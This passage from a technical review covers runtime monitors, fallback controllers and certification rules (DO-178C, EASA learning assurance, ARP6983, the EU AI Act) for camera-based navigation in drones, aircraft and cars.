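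Comparing values with a recent average detects sudden changes better than slow ones. If the number of points falls by 5% per image, more than 90% are gone after ten seconds, but each count is still about three quarters of the recent average, so this weight stays close to 1. Gomez and colleagues chose relative values for the satellite receiver because the receiver's protection level is too pessimistic at startup.

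The system was tested in 360 simulated drives through cities, forests and tunnels in varied weather. In each drive, one deliberate fault either reduced the number of visible satellites or made one or both cameras go black or freeze. The measure of accuracy for each drive was the root-mean-square position error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

| System | Median drive | Average over drives | Worst drive |
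|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning only | 20.1 m | 62.7 m | 3,140 m |
| Visual mapping only | 16.2 m | 68.3 m | 1,094 m |
| Both, with fixed weights | 6.1 m | 23.4 m | 660 m |
| Both, with the safety cage | 4.9 m | 8.5 m | 84 m |

Combining the two sources produced most of the improvement in the median drive. The safety cage mainly reduced extreme errors, though an error of 84 m still puts a car far off the road. Visual mapping alone was usually better at measuring movement from one moment to the next, because satellite corrections can make the combined position jump.

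According to ESA's *Final Presentation* on the project, the safety cage detected most position errors but raised frequent false alarms. The team has not yet established how quickly the cage raises an alarm, or calculated a protection level for the combined position. All the tests were simulations. The system had no inertial sensors, which could have bridged short failures of both sources.

Combining sources also lets an undetected fault in one affect the result. Thys and colleagues instead run two separate filters, one using satellite positioning and the other using the camera. Both also use inertial and barometric data. The aircraft uses the satellite filter until the system declares satellite service unavailable, then switches to the camera filter. A camera fault cannot affect the position while satellite service is working, but the aircraft has to detect when that service has failed, which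 is difficult during spoofing.

### Judging the danger instead of the error

A perception error may be harmless, so some monitors are designed to predict whether it will cause an accident. Chakraborty and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise views from which TaxiNet would later steer the aircraft off the runway. They used 240,000 simulated images from three airports in the morning and at night, and tested the classifier on evening images from these airports and two others. They used conformal prediction to set the classifier's threshold, aiming to catch 99.5% of the dangerous images.

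On average, the classifier caught 99.2% of the dangerous images and classified 89.8% of all images correctly. At San Francisco, one of the new airports, it caught 99.9% but raised a false alarm on almost three in ten images. It also missed failures caused by yellow lines on a runway, because none of the training runways had them.

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to cars. Its network, SPARQ, receives the traffic scene, the car's planned path and a report from a separate monitor, which might give the estimated position and speed of a vehicle the cameras missed. It rates the plan as safe, risky or critical. If the plan is unsafe, SPARQ rates alternatives and suggests a better one, such as changing lanes.

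In tests on recorded traffic from Las Vegas with simulated perception failures, SPARQ identified 92% of the critical plans, and 72% of its critical warnings were correct. A method that accounts for everywhere the missed vehicle could go also found 92%, but only 35% of its warnings were correct, so it would stop the car much more often. SPARQ can account for a missed vehicle only if the other monitor has detected it, so it does not solve the original detection problem.

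### Switching to a fallback

Detecting an error helps only if the vehicle can respond safely. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) therefore treats error detection and recovery as two necessary parts of fault tolerance. In a common design, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally steers the vehicle, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. The simple controller needs a safe action it can still perform with the remaining sensors.

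| Action | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stop | Enough room to brake, and a vehicle that can stand still |
| Hover | A measurement of position or speed that does not depend on the failed camera |
| Climb | Free space above, so not indoors or under a bridge |
| Land | Clear, fairly level ground and control of sideways speed |
| Abandon a landing approach | Enough height and engine power, and a clear path ahead |

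Chakraborty and colleagues braked the taxiing aircraft gradually, reducing its speed by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image until the view was safe again or the aircraft stopped. This cut the share of starting states that led the aircraft off the runway from 25.8% to 14.8%. At 25 images a second, however, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop this way. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be due more to weak braking than to missed detections.

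A vehicle can also plan so that it always has a safe action available. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that follows a path only if the vehicle could still reach a safe recovery area after losing its vision. In one simulation, a drone that has to cross a road keeps a landing area on the near side within reach, slows down, and crosses only after finding a path that would let it land on the far side. The drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor, so they show the value of planning for a failure but don't test how reliably the drone would detect one.

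### False alarms and delay

A small error rate per image causes many false alarms. At 10 images a second, a camera records 36,000 images an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour. If real faults occur once in 100 hours, almost every alarm is false, and a drone that landed at each one would be useless.

Engineers therefore combine the monitor's results over several images. In the table, we assume that the monitor flags 1% of good images and 90% of bad ones, and that its mistakes are independent from one image to the next.

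| Alarm rule | False alarms per hour | Faults detected | Time since the first bad image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged image | 360 | 90% | 0 s |
| Three in a row | 0.04 | 73% | 0.2 s |
| Any three of five | 0.2 | 99% | Up to 0.4 s |

Waiting for three flagged images nearly eliminates false alarms but delays the response by at least 0.2 s. In the earlier braking example, a drone flying at 2.2 m/s could tolerate a total delay of only 0.13 s, so it would hit the obstacle if it waited for three images. At 1.41 m/s it could tolerate 0.71 s, which leaves time for any of the three rules.

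However, mistakes on successive images are rarely independent. If every false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the 360 flags an hour form about 180 runs, and a quarter of these are at least three images long. The three-in-a-row rule then raises 45 false alarms an hour instead of one every 28 hours. Waiting longer before raising an alarm helps little if a patch of glare stays in view for several seconds.

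### The cost in computing time

Once the software has calculated the position, a residual check on four corners takes roughly a thousand multiplications, compared with the 41 million that the small steering network PULP-Dronet needs per image. In VAIPOSA, the visual mapping took 89 ms per pair of images, and Gomez and colleagues describe the extra time for the timed checks as almost negligible.

Monitors that run additional neural networks take much longer to run. Five copies of PULP-Dronet, run one after another on the GAP8 chip, would take about 0.26 s, compared with 0.053 s for one. Chakraborty and colleagues' classifier reduced the taxiing system's update rate from 33 to 25 per second, adding about 10 ms per image. SPARQ rates 256 plans in 24 ms. Valentin and colleagues' corner-finding networks processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

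None of these teams reports timings on a chip as small as the GAP9, but the taxiing classifier's size allows a rough estimate. It uses a standard network, EfficientNet-B0, with about 5 million weights and 390 million multiplications per image. The drone-racing network described earlier is of similar size and took 30 ms on the GAP9, so the classifier would probably take at least as long. That could halve the update rate of a drone whose main network also takes 30 ms. Running the classifier on only every fifth image would reduce its average time to about 6 ms per image, but a fault could then go unchecked for four images. A rule that waits for three flagged images would also take five times as long to raise an alarm.

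## What evidence do regulators ask for?

Before an airliner can carry a new navigation system, its manufacturer has to convince an aviation regulator that the system is safe enough. For software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that American and European regulators accept. DO-178C lists objectives for the development process, such as testing every requirement, and the manufacturer supplies evidence that it met each one. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate for software. Neural networks can meet some of these objectives but not others, so regulators and standards bodies are working out what other evidence to accept.

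### Assurance levels

The number of objectives depends on how much harm the software could do. A safety assessment of the aircraft gives each piece of software a design assurance level from A to E.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
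| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly higher workload | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

### Why learned weights fit the rules badly

DO-178C assumes that engineers write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones, and write code to meet those. An engineer can point to the line of code that sounds a warning when the aircraft is below 60 m with its wheels up, and name the requirement behind it. In a neural network, the code is a few loops that multiply and add, and the behaviour depends on the weights. PULP-Dronet, the small steering network, has 320,000 weights, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement.

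Engineers can find functions that nobody asked for by tracing code to requirements and by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. From Level C upwards, the tests have to run every statement, and a statement that never runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or unused code. Engineers learn almost nothing about a network from this measure. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A network that mistakes a side marking for the runway's centre line would get the same score as one that doesn't.

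### The runway-sign study

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, examine to what extent a neural network can satisfy the existing rules. They consider three roles for a network that finds airport signs in camera images.

| Role | Level |
|---|---|
| Read signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them | D |
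| Warn of a "do not enter" sign, and brake if the pilot doesn't react | C |
| Guide an aircraft that taxis by itself | B or A, depending on the aircraft |

In clear weather and normal light, the network had to detect at least 95% of signs that were 10 to 30 pixels high in a 128 × 128 image. It also had to process each image within 100 ms. The researchers generated 500 images of four American airports with a flight simulator and kept 150 for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. A detection counted as correct if the network identified the right type of sign and its box overlapped the true one by more than half. In separate tests with poor light or visibility, the network was allowed to report nothing, but not to report a wrong sign.

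The study covers 11 development and verification objectives for Level D. Its main idea is to treat the training images as part of the requirements, because they define what the network should do. Reviewers checked that the images were accurate and consistent with each other and with the written requirements. The team sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each one tests, so reviewers could confirm that every requirement had a test. Tests on a PC provided the evidence that the network met its requirements and handled abnormal images.

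Dmitriev and colleagues left out three objectives: designing the software architecture, loading the program onto the aircraft's computer, and showing that it works there. They argue that ordinary methods are enough for these, and conclude that a Level D version can meet all the objectives. Showing that the program works on the aircraft's computer may be harder than they suggest, since a network can give different answers on different hardware, or when it processes one image at a time instead of ten.

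The network detected more than 99% of the signs in the combined test images, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if it made no errors on 50 independent real images, its true miss rate could be almost 6%, above the permitted 5%. The researchers also repeatedly tested the network, studied its failures and retrained it. Cima and colleagues warn that reusing a test set can invalidate conclusions about new images, because engineers gradually fit the network to the test. Dmitriev and colleagues present their real-image test as a demonstration of the method, not a full test campaign.

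At Level C and above, the obstacles were structural coverage and the detailed requirements, which a network doesn't have. The researchers were evaluating four ways around them:

- combining the network with a different, redundant system, so that the network itself needs only Level D
- measuring which ranges of neuron values the tests have covered
- running large numbers of randomly varied taxiing scenarios
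- monitoring the neurons in operation for values outside their normal range

None of these is an established substitute yet. For example, nobody has worked out how much neuron coverage each assurance level should require. The Level D result was possible largely because Level D requires little evidence about how the software works inside.

### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA's alternative, learning assurance, replaces some of the evidence about code with evidence about data and training. EASA developed it with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft, and first published it in 2020. The table follows the steps that Cima and colleagues describe, using a network that finds runway corners as an example.

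| Step | What the manufacturer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Defines the task, performance and operating conditions | Corners within two pixels, in daylight, from up to 5 km away |
| Data management | Collects, labels and divides the data | Separate training, validation and test images |
| Learning management | Chooses candidate networks, error measures and training software | Three network designs, compared by their largest corner error |
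| Training | Trains the candidates and picks the best | The network with the smallest error on validation images |
| Learning verification | Tests the chosen network and studies its failures | Large errors on wet runways, passed on to the safety assessment |
| Implementation | Converts the network for the aircraft's computer | Weights rounded to 8 bits |
| Verification on the device | Checks accuracy, running time and memory use | The same test images, run on the aircraft's computer |
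| Independent data check | Confirms that the data fit the requirements and that the team used them correctly | No test images among the training images |
| System verification | Tests the complete system against its requirements | Test flights |

Engineers verify the network after training to find learning errors while they are still fairly easy to fix. They verify it again on the device to find errors introduced when the network was converted to run there.

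EASA set out its expectations in its 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of its objectives. For robustness, manufacturers have to show that the network tolerates small disturbances and noise, and test its behaviour in adverse conditions. They also have to quantify how much worse the network could perform on new data than on the data used to develop it.

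A simple bound of this kind comes from a test set of *n* independent images. With a confidence of 1 − *δ*,

true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*))

If the network fails on 1% of 10,000 test images, its true failure rate is below about 2.5% with 99% confidence. This holds only if the team stops changing the network before seeing the test results, and if the images it processes in use come from the same conditions as the test images. A 2.5% bound is also far too weak for the rare failures that matter on a landing approach.

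The manufacturer must define the operating conditions and show that the data cover them. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, developers have no further guidance on how to define these conditions. This gap is serious because dangerous conditions can be hard to foresee. For example, specifying only "daylight" would have included the sun angles at which glare made Li and colleagues' simulated landings fail.

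The manufacturer has to document every conversion made in moving the trained network to the device and show that it doesn't degrade the network's behaviour. Rounding the weights to fewer bits would therefore need its own evidence, and code generators that produce simple, traceable programs could make this evidence easier to provide. If the on-board computer or its software changes later, the manufacturer must work out which evidence is still valid.

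Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA also initially accepts only networks at Level C or below that were trained before flight on labelled examples. EASA doesn't allow a lower level just because the network is one part of a larger system. This rule may restrict the redundancy option from the runway-sign study.

### European rules in late 2026

EASA's guidance is not yet binding. On 10 November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for formal rules on AI in aviation, which covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It took comments until 10 March 2026. A second proposal is to apply these general requirements to particular fields, such as aircraft design and drone operations. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (Bailey) said the second proposal was due in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of 10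 September, EASA had neither published it nor answered the comments on the first.

Besides the assurance levels, EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI works with them and can act under their oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. A drone that navigates by camera without human supervision would be Level 3, even if a failure could do little harm. The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2.

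On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its guidance that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules). It is the first version to address vehicles that fly without a person involved. The consultation closed on 12 August, but the new issue is still a proposal.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that would supply the detailed process DO-178C lacks for neural networks. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft limited to Level C and below and to networks that do not change after training. An earlier ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the target for publication was June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European working group, lists the standard as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

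If an undetected position error during a landing could destroy the aircraft, the function that provides the position needs Level A. Because of the limit to Level C, a network could not provide the position alone under either EASA's initial policy or the draft standard. It could still advise a pilot, or support a system whose safety does not depend on it.

### The American approach and first approvals

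The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual projects instead of general rules. Under its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the FAA keeps existing methods wherever they work and begins with low-risk uses and networks that do not learn in flight. It settles new questions for each project in an "issue paper", which records the evidence that the agency and the manufacturer have agreed on.

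One such agreement concerns a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm and needs only Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved a method for showing that the network complies with the rules. The agreement covers evidence and does not approve a product, and the network does not use a camera. This account comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works.

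Vision systems are at an earlier stage in the published European material. EASA's 2024 guidance includes Daedalean's landing guidance and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing, but only as worked examples of the process. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to approve its first AI systems by the end of 2025. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that AI assistance for aircrew was "already being explored" and named no approved vision-navigation product.

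Small drones face much lighter rules. In Europe, people can fly most drones under 25 kg without prior authorisation if they keep the drone below 120 m and in sight, and follow rules on distance from people. A manufacturer can therefore sell such a drone with neural obstacle avoidance without producing the evidence an airliner needs. That may change for some uses, since EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the drone regulations among those the agency intends to amend.

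### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera network that misses a pedestrian in fog. Like learning assurance, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the data and the whole life of the system.

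The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets requirements for high-risk AI, such as data quality, robustness and human oversight. As adopted, these apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the type of system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The requirements apply only indirectly to aircraft and cars, which have their own safety laws. Regulators must take the requirements into account when they write new rules for these vehicles, and EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act's requirements.

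### Should regulators require proofs?

Regulators already accept mathematical proofs for ordinary software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets manufacturers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. For neural networks, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring proofs as one acceptable form of evidence, alongside runtime monitors and automatically generated tests. SAE International and EUROCAE put more weight on measured performance, describing safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

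That view works only if the thresholds come from an analysis of the whole vehicle. A network could meet a threshold on average accuracy, for example, and still make small errors like those that led the taxiing aircraft off the runway.

The case for requiring proofs is that structural coverage does not show what tests of a neural network have missed, and testing alone cannot show that failure rates are low enough for airliners. Verifiers are now fast enough for a regulator to reasonably demand proofs for networks with only a few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu.

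A general requirement for proof about neural networks that process camera images could do harm. Engineers can usually prove only narrow properties of these networks, such as resistance to tiny pixel changes. To meet the requirement, they might choose a network that is easier to verify but less accurate.

A regulator would also need evidence that the verifier itself is correct. Under EASA's approach to AI-based tools, a tool may not need separate approval if someone independently checks all its results, but it does need approval if a safety decision relies on unchecked results. By the same logic, engineers could use a verifier without separate approval to search for counterexamples, which are easy to check. A verifier whose proofs support an approval would need evidence that it is correct, or would have to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

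Regulators could also set different requirements for different parts of the system. They could require a proof that the vehicle stays safe while the perception error is within a stated limit. They could accept tests, supported by proofs where these cover realistic changes, as evidence that the camera network stays within that limit.
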